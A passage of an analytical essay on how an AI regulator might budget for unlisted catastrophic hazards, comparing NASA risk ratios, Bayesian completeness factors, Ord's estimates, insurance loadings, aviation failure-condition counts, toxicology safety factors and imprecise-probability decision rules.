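The reactor accidents are better evidence. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments contributed to the core melt, and the *Reactor Safety Study* had not included them in its estimate. At Chernobyl, operators made errors of a kind that risk analyses did not cover at the time. Counting only these two accidents gives a rate about 2.7 times the study's prediction, which would cap listed risk at 27. I wouldn't put much weight on a figure based on two accidents. These causes also may not count as unlisted, since analysts can know about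 operator errors and still leave them out.

Another assumption is that unknown risk rises and falls with known risk. Benjamin and colleagues defend it by pointing out that a good safety measure often prevents more than the accident that prompted it. After Columbia, NASA photographed the surface of each Shuttle in orbit to look for damage from foam, and the photographs could also show damage from tiny meteoroids and space debris. Monitoring all use of an AI model might similarly catch a kind of harm nobody was looking for.

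Many AI safeguards are narrower. Suppose a developer adds a filter that stops its model answering questions about dangerous viruses, which reduces the risk from biological misuse from 20 to 5 and total listed risk from 60 to 45. If unlisted risk is estimated at four times listed risk, that estimate falls from 240 to 180, although the filter has done nothing about unlisted hazards. Benjamin and colleagues accept that the link between listed and unlisted risk does not hold when a measure deals with only one scenario.

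Their data also reflect learning from repeated failures. A new rocket's failure probability typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers found and removed the cause of each failure. A regulator can't accept a series of AI catastrophes to learn the same way, although smaller incidents may teach some of the same lessons. A long record also doesn't guarantee that risk keeps falling. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's external tank, more debris struck the spacecraft, and the estimated chance of losing the crew rose by about 80%. Developers change AI models far more often than NASA changed the Shuttle, so it is hard to say what would count as 125 operations of "the same or equivalent" system.

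Finally, two of the three hazards in the example involve deliberate attacks. Dezfuli and colleagues advise against giving an attack an absolute probability, because it can change quickly with political conditions and because attackers prefer methods that their targets don't expect. They recommend assuming that the attack takes place and estimating how likely it is to succeed. This estimate is useful for testing safeguards, but it isn't a yearly probability. A regulator who followed this advice would have no figure for biological or cyber misuse to put in the budget or multiply by a ratio.

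The NASA work is still good evidence that risk estimates for new and complex systems tend to be too low, and that the true risk is often several times higher. This is a reason to doubt that a system with a listed risk of 60 is within a tolerance of 100. But the regulator can't work out from this evidence how much of the underestimate comes from hazards missing from the list.

### Working back from the total

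Two of the same engineers later proposed a method that doesn't depend on a fixed ratio. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, start with a belief about the total risk and subtract the part that the assessment explains. Let $P_T$ be the probability that a system fails from any cause, $P_K$ the probability that it fails from a known cause, and $P_U$ the probability that it fails from an unknown one. If known and unknown causes are independent, then

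$$P_T = P_K + P_U - P_K P_U$$

The last term avoids counting twice the cases in which both kinds of cause occur. Rearranging gives

$$P_U = \frac{P_T - P_K}{1 - P_K}$$

If the assessment gives a known risk of 0.1 and experts believe the total is 0.3, the unknown risk is 0.2 divided by 0.9, or about 0.22. To allow for uncertainty, Everett and Dezfuli also run the calculation with a range of values for each quantity and get an average of 0.23. That version assumes that the known and unknown risks are high or low together, as they might be if both depend on how well an organisation manages safety. They acknowledge that one could also argue for treating the two risks as independent.

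They then let the assessment change the experts' belief about the total. To do this they introduce a completeness factor, the fraction of total risk that the assessment has found:

$$C = \frac{P_K}{P_T}$$

If an assessment finds a risk of 0.1 and people think this is 30% of the total, the estimated total is about 0.33. That share is the completeness factor, $C$, and it converts to the margin ratio by $k = 1/C - 1$. A ratio of 4 means that the assessment has found 20% of the risk. A budget without a reserve assumes that the assessment has found all of the risk, which Everett and Dezfuli call the most optimistic assumption possible.

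All this depends on having a reasonable belief about the total before the assessment begins. People have one for rockets, because the failure rates of launch vehicles have historically levelled off at around 1 in 200. Everett and Dezfuli therefore think it reasonable to doubt that a new vehicle will do better than, say, 1 in 500. They say such beliefs are possible because most engineered systems are evolutionary rather than revolutionary.

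For AI, people disagree about the total risk. When probabilities are small, the formula roughly subtracts the listed risk from the total, so any disagreement about the total produces a disagreement of about the same size about the reserve. Suppose an assessment of listed hazards across all AI came to 60 in 100,000 a year. The AI experts' median forecast in the XPT, about 164, would leave about 104 for unlisted hazards. The superforecasters' 28 would be less than the listed risk alone, which is impossible, so either the forecast or the assessment would need revising.

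Everett and Dezfuli argue that the need for a prior belief isn't a serious limitation, because a person with no view about the total risk has no grounds for suspecting that unknown causes exist. I don't think this holds for AI. An assessor who has just watched a search uncover a new kind of hazard has good reason to think the list of known hazards is incomplete, even if she has no idea what the total risk is.

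They also suggest starting from a prior that assumes as little as possible and updating it with evidence such as expert opinion and the histories of similar systems. The simplest such prior treats every yearly probability of catastrophe between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so the average is 50%. After $n$ years without a catastrophe, the average falls to $1/(n+2)$. On that evidence alone, reaching a tolerance of one in a thousand would take 998 years without a catastrophe.

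The method is more useful for showing what a decision assumes. To approve the model in the example, a regulator must believe that the listed hazards make up at least 60% of the total risk. Officials and developers can argue about that share more easily than about whether unlisted hazards add 20 or 50 in 100,000.

### Ord's figure for the unforeseen

The best-known published number for dangers nobody has identified comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, within the next hundred years. He puts the total chance at about 1 in 6 and the chance from AI at 1 in 10. He gives 1 in 50 to other human-caused risks that he doesn't list separately, and 1 in 30 to unforeseen human-caused risks, which is the only one of these estimates that resembles a reserve.

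Spread evenly over the century, a 1 in 30 risk is about 34 in 100,000 a year. A regulator couldn't simply copy this figure, because it covers every human activity, not just AI or a single model, and excludes catastrophes that humanity would recover from.

Ord's estimate is more informative as a ratio. Unforeseen risks make up about a fifth of his total, or about a quarter of all the other risks combined. A margin ratio of a quarter would cap listed risk at 80, and the model would pass. The ratios Benjamin and colleagues suggest for new systems are much higher, and the model would fail under them. This may be partly because their ratios also cover underestimated hazards, while Ord could allow for underestimation in his figures for the risks he names.

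Ord asks readers not to treat his numbers as completely objective or precise, and says they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". A figure that could easily be three times too high or too low is accurate enough for his purpose of comparing risks that differ by factors of a thousand. A regulator needs more precision, because with that margin of error and an estimate of 34, the true value could be anywhere from about 11 to about 100, and the decision in the example changes at 40.

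Ord's figure for unforeseen dangers is also harder to examine than his figure for AI, because nobody can divide an unforeseen danger into steps that a critic could challenge separately. According to Risk Frontiers' *Ranking of Potential Causes of Human Extinction*, Ord gets to 10% for AI in two steps. He takes the typical expert view to be that AI smarter than humans has about a 50% chance of arriving this century. He then gives humanity an 80% chance of surviving its arrival in control of its own future, which leaves a 20% chance of failure, and half of 20% is 10%.

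Some readers think the estimates are too high. One objected online that extinction is very difficult to cause, since some people live in remote villages or are at sea in submarines. The same reader argued that if unforeseen risks had a 3% chance of causing extinction, we should have seen many smaller disasters of the same kind, such as ones that killed a tenth of humanity. Another reader replied that most of these dangers would come from technologies that don't exist yet, so we can infer little from their absence in history. That seems right, but it also means we can't use history to favor 1 in 30 over 1 in 300. A reviewer of the book worried that people might anchor on Ord's numbers and give them more weight than he intended.

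### What AI researchers gave to "other"

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* includes a catch-all category that concerns only AI. The survey went to 135 researchers, of whom 75 replied. Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five described scenarios and an "other" category. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each described scenario and 20% for "other".

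If a regulator took 20% as the share of risk missing from its list, the margin ratio would be a quarter, as with Ord's figures, and the model would pass. But participants in the car experiments gave "all other problems" only about 30% to 50% of what it should have received. If the researchers made the same mistake, their 20% should have been between 40% and 67%, which gives a margin ratio between two-thirds and 2. The model would only just pass at two-thirds and would fail at any higher ratio.

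This correction is an illustration, since nobody has tested whether AI researchers make the same mistake as students and mechanics. The 20% may also need correcting in the other direction, because respondents could use "other" for any scenario the survey left out, including ones they knew well. Much of it may therefore belong to hazards that a regulator would already have listed.

### Missing scenarios in AI risk models

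None of the recently proposed AI risk models seems to include a separate number for unlisted hazards. If anyone had a good way to estimate that number, these models would probably use it.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) comes nearest to a method for estimating the reserve. It proposes modelling a set of representative scenarios in detail, estimating how each relates to its broader risk category, and using that estimate to turn the overall risk threshold into a limit for each scenario. For example, if analysts thought that one type of cyberattack accounted for a tenth of all cyber risk, they could give it a tenth of the cyber limit. The other nine-tenths would cover attacks they hadn't modelled, including some they hadn't thought of. That would work like a reserve inside the category, but it would leave nothing for a hazard outside every category. The paper also acknowledges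 that its choice of scenarios may favour those that were common in the past. One it might miss is an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with AI worms, where the attacker, the target and the method would all be new.

Other researchers try to make the list of hazards more complete. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes tracing chains of cause and effect forwards from what a system can do and backwards from the harms it might cause. In Jackson and colleagues' description of the framework, assessors work through a structured catalogue of a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. This should find hazards that a discussion of familiar scenarios would miss. The assessors then combine the results into broad bands of risk, and any hazards the catalogue misses still count as zero.

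Developers tend to keep the search for new hazards separate from their risk estimates. In one of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, the company says its risk assessment "covers known potential risks" and that it holds periodic exercises to anticipate others. Those exercises might add a hazard to the list of known risks, but they don't produce a figure for the hazards still undiscovered.

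Everett and Dezfuli's method could fill this gap in principle. They add a branch for unknown causes at each level of a risk model. An AI modeller could do the same, and would have data for the lower levels. If a company's testers predict how people will get round a safeguard, and the company later records how they did, the share that the testers missed is a measured completeness factor. With hundreds of attempts a month, the figure could soon be fairly precise. It would improve the estimate for misuse, which is already a listed hazard, but unlisted hazards can't be measured this way because they have no safeguards to test.

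## Setting the reserve by rule instead of by estimate

Neither NASA's accident ratios nor expert judgement gives a well-supported estimate of unlisted AI risk. A regulator could still set a reserve by rule, as a town sets a speed limit, and defend it by its results. Insurers, aviation regulators and toxicologists have all used numbers they couldn't show to be correct, so their experience is a fair test of this defence.

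### Two charges of arbitrariness

Someone who calls a reserve of 20 in 100,000 arbitrary may mean that there is no reason to have a reserve at all, or that there is no reason to choose 20 over 25. Only the second objection applies to a speed limit. Fast cars kill people, so a town has a reason to set some limit. The town can't show that 50 kilometres an hour is better than 48, but hardly anyone minds, because it has to choose a number, drivers need to know it in advance, and nearby numbers would have worked about as well.

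There is also a reason to have a reserve, since lists of hazards for new technologies have often been incomplete. But its size is harder to defend than the town's speed limit. People know how long cars take to stop and what a collision does to a pedestrian, so nobody proposes a limit of 5 or 500 for a town. The candidate sizes for a reserve are much further apart. With a tolerance of 100, Ord's figures imply holding back 20 for unlisted hazards, while the NASA ratio for new technology built in a hurry implies holding back 80.

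I think a defender of the reserve can admit that the first number is a guess, as long as someone would notice if it were badly wrong and could then change it.

### Insurers and events not in data

Solvency II, the European Union's financial rules for insurers, requires them to set aside the probability-weighted average of all possible future claims. An insurer's records contain only what has already happened, so it has to add an amount for possible events missing from them, which actuaries call "events not in data". Lloyd's, the London insurance market, listed some examples in its 2011 guidance, including claims over the sweetener aspartame, court rulings that raise compensation, and a tsunami hitting Florida. Insurers must also allow for events that nobody has named.

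Lloyd's recommended a method that starts from a guess about how far an insurer can see. Suppose it can foresee every outcome except those so bad that they happen less than once in 200 years. Its estimate is then the average of a distribution with the worst 0.5% cut off. If the actuary assumes a shape for the whole distribution, she can calculate how much the missing tail would add to the average. Kirk and Krvavych (2016), in *ENID Loading*, give the formula for a log-normal distribution, a common choice with a long tail of large losses:

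$$\text{loading} = \frac{p}{\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \sigma\right)} - 1, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\ln(1+v^2)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of outcomes that the insurer can foresee, $v$ is the standard deviation of its claims estimate divided by the average, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a cut-off of 1 in 200, $p$ is 0.995. If $v$ is 15%, $\sigma$ is about 0.149 and the denominator is 0.9924, so the loading is 0.26%. An insurer with £100 million set aside would add £260,000.

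If the same insurer could foresee only as far as a 1-in-20 outcome, it would add £1.9 million, and at 1 in 8 it would add £4 million. These figures are slightly low, because the formula takes $v$ from data that lack the worst outcomes. After correcting for this, Kirk and Krvavych get a loading of 3% at about 1 in 12 and 5% at about 1 in 8.

The result therefore depends heavily on the cut-off, and Lloyd's own numbers are hard to reconcile. Its early calculations from market data suggested loadings of 3% to 5%, but its guidance suggested that insurers could assume they foresee events up to the 1-in-200 level, to match the capital rules. With that assumption, Kirk and Krvavych calculate a loading below 0.75% for the usual range of $v$. Kirk, who worked on the guidance, recalls thinking that something had to be done, that "surely it can't be a big number", and that better methods would follow.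 He and Krvavych conclude that the original figures were sensible, which seems generous to me.

Other actuaries have been more critical. A working party of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries reported in *Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers* (2015) that the profession had not agreed on a method, or on whether to make the allowance at all. It found that actuaries usually have very little evidence for the share of claims missing from their data. They also risk counting an event twice if a cautious manager has already added something for it. The working party knew of no reliable benchmarks, and Lloyd's has said that nobody should use its suggested figures as benchmarks. Two insurers with identical policies may need different loadings if only one has allowed for a pending court case in its main estimate.

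Another problem with using the method for AI is that it assumes unseen losses continue the curve of the seen ones, so it estimates rarer and larger versions of familiar claims. A new disease or a change in the law may not fall on that curve. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British insurers, similarly says in *Technical provisions and internal models for general insurers* (2014) that events missing from the data are not necessarily extreme or rare.

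The insurance rules also give less support to a reserve set by convention than they seem to. The loading is part of a best estimate and must not include extra prudence. In principle it can even be negative, if the events missing from the data are mostly favourable. The PRA tells firms that "applying a simple percentage uplift without justification is not an adequate method". An insurer that held back 3% because that is customary would break this rule.

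Insurers can learn from their mistakes, though slowly, because claims arrive every year and an actuary can check which ones had causes absent from the earlier data. According to Kirk and Krvavych, most past failures to set aside enough money came from such claims, including those at Lloyd's in the late 1980s and the 1990s. An insurer that gets the loading wrong can also draw on separate capital. An AI regulator doesn't have catastrophes to learn from every year, and no second fund could compensate for the deaths from one. Lloyd's also suggested a simpler method, which was to look back over 30 or 40 years and count how often a new kind of claim appeared. A regulator could do the same for AI, but would have to count smaller harms.

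### The hundred failure conditions in aviation

Aviation regulators have used an assumed number for much longer. The Federal Aviation Administration gives the history in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the safety of aircraft systems. In the 1960s, British officials certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. They concluded that these systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million flight hours.

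To check a design against that total, somebody would have had to calculate the probability of every hazard and add them all up, which the officials considered impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and divided the total equally:

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

Engineers could then examine one failure condition at a time and ask whether it would happen less than once in a billion hours.

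*AMJ25.1309 Change15*, the predecessor of Europe's current guidance, AMC 25.1309, states that "it is assumed, arbitrarily, that there are about 100" such conditions. The FAA's account doesn't call the number arbitrary. The difference between "no more than" 100 and "about" 100 matters. If an aircraft has 60 catastrophic conditions, all exactly at the limit, they use up 60% of the target and leave 40% for conditions that the engineers missed. If it has 150 at the limit, the total exceeds the target by 50%, although every condition passes.

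An assumed count can therefore work like a reserve. Suppose the AI regulator in the example assumed four possible hazards and gave each a limit of 25 in 100,000. The model would pass with biological misuse at 20, cyber misuse at 15 and loss of control at 25, and the fourth share would be left for a hazard nobody has listed. If the regulator assumed five hazards, each limit would be 20, and the model would fail on loss of control.

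The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft built under them have remained acceptably safe in service. This is evidence because, at one accident per ten million hours, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year should have five such accidents annually. If it had twenty, regulators would soon know that something was wrong. A regulator would learn far less about its AI reserve from a thousand models running for a year without a catastrophe.

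Even in aviation, the good safety record doesn't show that a hundred was the right number, because designers also had to follow a fail-safe principle that no single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophe. The FAA warns that meeting the one-in-a-billion figure isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and that the figures are not its goals for accident rates. Corrections have often concerned something other than the number. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress told the FAA to pay more attention to how manufacturers document failures and how quickly pilots respond to them. The FAA's 2024 guidance covers both and doesn't change the probabilities.

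The agency exempts emergency evacuation equipment from the probability requirements because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine how likely one is. It asks for particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead.

### Tenfold factors in toxicology

Toxicologists have done the most to turn a convention into something they can measure. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a hundredfold margin for chemicals in food. A regulator divides the highest daily dose that did animals no harm by 100. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people is 0.5. Toxicologists later explained the 100 as a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than rats, times another ten because some people are more sensitive than others.

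Lehman and Fitzhugh had reasons for using a margin, but most of the evidence for its size came later. In 1983 Michael Dourson and Jerry Stara compared the factors with experimental results, including data on how much rats vary in their response to poisons, and found that a factor of ten was large enough for most of the chemicals. In 1993 Andrew Renwick proposed dividing each factor into one part for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and another for how strongly its tissues react. He split the factor of ten for the step from animals to people into 4 and 2.5.

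This lets measurements replace part of the convention. If tests show that people and rats remove a certain chemical equally fast, a regulator can drop the 4, and the overall factor falls from 100 to 25. The limit in the example then rises from 0.5 to 2 milligrams. The full factor applies until somebody does the tests, so a manufacturer that wants a higher limit has a reason to pay for them.

The US Environmental Protection Agency also applies a factor, usually of 3 or 10, when important studies are missing, for example when nobody has tested whether a chemical affects reproduction. This comes closer to a reserve, because it allows for harm that the existing studies could not have found. But the agency knows which study is missing and can remove the factor when someone completes it, whereas nobody could specify a study that would remove the need for an AI reserve.

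Toxicologists could check their factors without waiting for a mass poisoning. They had results for many chemicals, and could test animals at several doses and measure how people differ at harmless doses. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a record of the minor and moderate harms that appeared after each model's release, and whether assessors had listed them beforehand. If assessors regularly missed a third of the kinds of minor harm, a regulator would have good reason to distrust a reserve near zero. But the regulator would still have to assume that assessors miss catastrophic hazards about as often as minor ones. They might miss them less often because they look harder for them, or more often because they have never seen one.

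### What a safety factor covers that a calculation misses

Engineers had a similar argument about whether to replace conventional safety factors with probabilities. Under the older practice, an engineer who expects a beam to carry 10 tonnes applies a safety factor of 2 and builds it to carry 20. In probabilistic design, she estimates how much the load and the material's strength vary, calculates the probability that the load exceeds the strength, and adjusts the beam until that probability is low enough.

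The philosophers Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson compared safety factors with probabilistic design in *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?* (2011). A safety factor is meant to protect against five things: loads heavier than expected, material weaker than expected, errors in the theory of how the structure fails, ways of failing that nobody knows about, and human mistakes. Engineers can usually measure how loads and materials vary, so a calculation deals with the first two well. They seldom have meaningful probabilities for the other three, and a calculation that leaves them out makes the structure look safer than it is. Doorn and Hansson conclude that engineers should use both methods, with calculation helping to set priorities and compare safety measures.

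The best argument I know for adopting a reserve as a rule comes from engineering. An engineer builds a stronger beam because it is more likely to survive many kinds of surprise, including ones she could not have described. She does this without claiming that unknown causes will double the load.

But extra strength doesn't help against every surprise. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted apart in a moderate wind, although it was strong enough for the loads its designers had considered. They had not understood how wind could make such a light, flexible deck oscillate, and making the bridge somewhat stronger against traffic would not have prevented the collapse.

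A reserve is also less direct than a safety factor, because it doesn't make anything stronger. It requires developers to reduce listed risks to leave more room for unlisted ones. With a reserve of 50, the virus filter from the earlier example would let the model pass by cutting listed risk from 60 to 45, but it would do nothing about unlisted hazards. Monitoring all use of the model would be more like the stronger beam, since it could limit a harm that nobody had predicted. A regulator that adopts a reserve should therefore consider how a developer gets under the limit as well as whether it does.

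### Conditions for a defensible rule

A regulator that admits its reserve is a convention can still use it fairly and consistently, but it has to set the reserve before anyone knows the result of the assessment. Once officials know that listed risk is 60, they can approve the model by choosing any reserve up to 40 or block it by choosing a larger one, and either choice will look reasonable afterwards.

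Somebody other than the developer should set the reserve. A developer gains from a release and bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it has a reason to prefer a small reserve. Aviation offers a workable model, in which the regulator sets the limit and the manufacturer analyses its own design. In toxicology, a company may also argue for a different figure if it brings data, which would be a useful provision here.

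The regulator should also publish where the number came from, even if its origin is embarrassing. The European aviation text is a good model because it uses the word "arbitrarily" to describe its assumption of a hundred failure conditions. Readers can't mistake the hundred for a real count, and anyone who has a better count knows which assumption to challenge. Publishing the number's origin answers the charge of false precision and partly meets the regulator's duty to give public reasons to those it restricts.

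The hardest condition to meet is that the regulator should say in advance what evidence would change the reserve. That evidence has to come from discoveries of new hazards, since catastrophes can't provide it. A regulator might announce a reserve of 30 in 100,000 for the coming year and pay outside teams to search for new hazards every six months. If a search finds a hazard with an estimated risk of at least 10 in 100,000, the reserve rises by 10. If four searches in a row find nothing, it falls by 5. These steps are conventions too, but they let the evidence move the reserve in both directions, and developers can predict how it will change.

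Such a rule would gradually correct a reserve that was much too small, if the searches were good enough to find something. It would be worse at correcting one that was too large, because searches that find nothing don't prove that the list is complete. It also gives the regulator no basis for choosing between a starting value of 30 and one of 50. I think the rule view therefore justifies having a reserve but only partly justifies its size. Insurers, aviation regulators and toxicologists could begin with a guess because they could recover if it turned out to be wrong.

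### Spare allowance, relabelling and complacency

Even a well-designed rule could lead developers to treat the reserve as spare allowance. Suppose the reserve is 20 and the limit for listed risk is 80. A developer whose model has a listed risk of 83 is only 3 over the limit, and can point to 20 that nobody is using. Project managers face the same pressure with contingency funds, which people tend to spend on ordinary overruns. The regulator can answer that the 20 isn't spare, because it stands for hazards that may already exist, and can forbid anyone to use it for a listed hazard.

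However, a strict ban may discourage developers from looking for new hazards. Under the rule with a starting reserve of 30, the model in the example passes with 10 to spare. Suppose its developer then discovers a new hazard, which the assessors put at 12, raising listed risk to 72. If the rule treats this discovery like one by an outside team, the reserve rises to 40. That leaves only 60 for listed hazards, so the model is now 12 over the limit. The regulator could reduce this problem by relying on outside teams to search for hazards and by giving developers time to deal with any hazards they report.

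Relabelling is a more serious danger. Suppose the reserve is 50 and a developer argues that loss of control is too speculative to estimate, so it belongs among the unknowns the reserve already covers. The developer's listed risk drops from 60 to 35 and its model passes, while an honest competitor with an identical model fails. A limit for each hazard, as in aviation, could instead be evaded by splitting a hazard into parts. A developer with a cyber risk of 30 and a limit of 25 could list attacks on power grids and attacks on banks separately, at 15 each, and both would pass.

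Insurance supervisors face a similar problem when an actuary removes an unusually large claim from the data as an outlier, which makes the remaining claims look more regular. The PRA tells firms to make an allowance for such claims unless they have shown that similar events could not happen again. An AI regulator could treat omitted hazards the same way. It would publish a dated list of hazards, define each one itself so that developers couldn't split or merge them, and require an estimate for every entry. A developer could remove an entry only by showing that its model couldn't cause that kind of harm. The reserve would then cover only hazards missing from the public list, regardless of what a developer claimed not to have considered.

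Complacency is harder to prevent, because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Once a budget has a line for unknown hazards, officials may feel they have dealt with those hazards and spend less on looking for them. I know of no experiment that tests this. The actuaries' working party notes that an insurer can calculate a loading without identifying a single missing event, which gives some reason to take the worry seriously. It still recommends bringing underwriters, claims managers and actuaries together to imagine what could go wrong, partly because the discussion challenges their assumptions about which risks are likely.

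A regulator could require a search for new hazards before a developer may use the reserve. A developer that had not let an outside team do this search would fail, however low its listed risk. The reserve would then add to this work, and developers could not use it as a reason to skip the search.

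## Ranges and break-even values in place of one number

A regulator can't show that a reserve of 30 is better than one of 50, so it might prefer a method that requires neither figure. It could report how strong its evidence is, work with a range of probabilities, or ask only whether unlisted risk is large enough to change its decision.

### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a CSET brief, argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. In its example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so their belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides can have stars, so the plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. If they had to give a single probability, they might say 1/3, because a third of the sides they have seen have stars.

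Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Lohn records an expert's view of a catastrophe as a triplet $[C, N, I]$, where $C$ is certainty that it will happen, $N$ is certainty that it won't, and $I$ is ignorance. The three add up to one, so

$$\text{belief} = C, \qquad \text{plausibility} = C + I, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

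For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Two experts who both put the probability of catastrophe at 0.25 may know very different amounts. One might have the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0]. She thinks she has all the evidence she needs, so her belief and plausibility are both 0.25. The other might have [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. He has almost no evidence either way, so his belief is 0.001 and his plausibility is 0.997. His 0.25 depends on a convention, since Lohn's formula ignores $I$. If he split his ignorance equally between the two outcomes, he would get 0.499.

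Experts can also agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. Lohn considers two groups from an earlier study, whose estimates of the probability of extinction caused by AI, 0.001 and 0.25, differed by a factor of 250. Triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would produce those estimates with identical belief, so the groups would disagree only about the evidence against extinction and about how much they didn't know. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility, and the reasons the groups gave suggest that their beliefs did differ. But a regulator whose assessors propose reserves of 20 and 50 could usefully ask each of them how strong the evidence is that the list is incomplete, and how strong the evidence is that it is complete.

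### A triplet for unlisted hazards

Lohn's die has a known number of sides, but nobody knows how many AI hazards there are. The regulator would therefore have to apply the triplet to a single event, a catastrophe from any cause that is not on a dated list of hazards.

Another of Lohn's examples suggests how to fill in the numbers. A witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This gives the jury a belief of 0.8 in his guilt but no belief in his innocence, because the accusation tells them nothing if the witness is unreliable. Similarly, if a search team reports that unlisted hazards will cause no catastrophe this year, and the regulator considers the team 80% reliable, the triplet is [0, 0.8, 0.2].

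The model in the common example has room for 40 in 100,000. A regulator that compared this with its belief, which is zero, would approve the model and return to the implicit zero. A regulator that compared it with the plausibility, which is 20,000 in 100,000, would refuse until it had a team that was 99.96% reliable. Neither comparison is really sound, because the budget consists of yearly probabilities, while belief measures the strength of evidence. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability.

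Combining several experts' estimates requires further choices. In the brief, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The analyst must decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance or certainty that no catastrophe will happen. If they are certainty, the experts partly contradict each other. The conflict is $0.15 \times 0.8 + 0.85 \times 0.2 = 0.29$, and the analyst needs a rule for handling it. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

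| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Lohn calls this variety of results an important shortcoming. He also says belief and plausibility, like probability, are "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and that policymakers should be just as sceptical of them. They might be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them, or more accurate if it is easier to judge an expert's reliability than the expert's claims. His main reason for using them is to communicate risk better. A regulator could sensibly publish a triplet beside its reserve to show how little evidence it had, but it couldn't calculate the reserve from the triplet.

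### Sets of probabilities

A risk budget can use a range of probabilities directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) represents the beliefs of a person with such a range as a committee, with each member holding one precise view that fits the evidence. If the members of the regulator's committee put unlisted risk between 5 and 30 in 100,000, they would all approve the model in the example. If their range is 50 to 80, they would all refuse it. If it is 5 to 80, they would disagree.

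Evidence can sometimes end the disagreement. Suppose unlisted hazards add 10 if the list is nearly complete and 90 if it is badly incomplete, and the members' confidence that it is badly incomplete runs from 10% to 90%. Their estimates then run from 18 to 82. If the assessor does the search described earlier, with the same odds of finding something, and finds nothing, the range becomes 11 to 50. If a second, independent search also finds nothing, the range becomes about 10 to 18, and every member would approve.

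This depends on leaving out the most extreme views. If the members' confidence ran from 0% to 100%, their estimates would still range from 10 to 90 however many searches found nothing, because a member who is certain that the list is badly incomplete will attribute every empty search to bad luck. Philosophers call this belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley replied that nobody should expect a model of complete ignorance to be useful, and that people who start close to complete ignorance can still learn. But the regulator then has to decide how close to complete ignorance to start. If it starts with 1% to 99% instead of 10% to 90%, it needs three empty searches before every member approves.

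While the members disagree, the regulator needs a decision rule. To compare the options, suppose that the model is worth $10 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. These invented values match the tolerance, since a risk of one in a thousand then costs exactly as much as the model is worth. If unlisted hazards add $u$ in 100,000, the net value of approving the model, in billions of dollars, is

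$$\frac{40-u}{10}$$

This is 3.5 when $u$ is 5, and −4 when $u$ is 80. Refusing is worth nothing.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several rules for such cases and uses a numerical example to show how they differ. Four of them give these results here:

| Rule | Options it permits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Any option, unless every member thinks the same alternative is better | Either |
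| E-admissibility | Any option that at least one member thinks is best | Either |
| Γ-maximin | The option with the highest minimum expected value | Refuse |
| Γ-maximax | The option with the highest maximum expected value | Approve |

The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* presents maximality as a natural extension of maximising expected value. Maximality is also the rule that commits its user to the least, but when it permits either option, it is little help to a developer waiting for an answer.

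Permitting either answer can also lead to poor results over a series of decisions. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Someone with no view about the coin may refuse each bet as it is offered, although accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Some philosophers reply with rules that forbid refusing both bets, while others deny that refusing both is irrational, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

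### Preparing for the worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought it made sense when three conditions hold: people can't assign reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and the other options have possible outcomes they could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the probabilities, most people would choose the second option and give up the chance of an extra $50.

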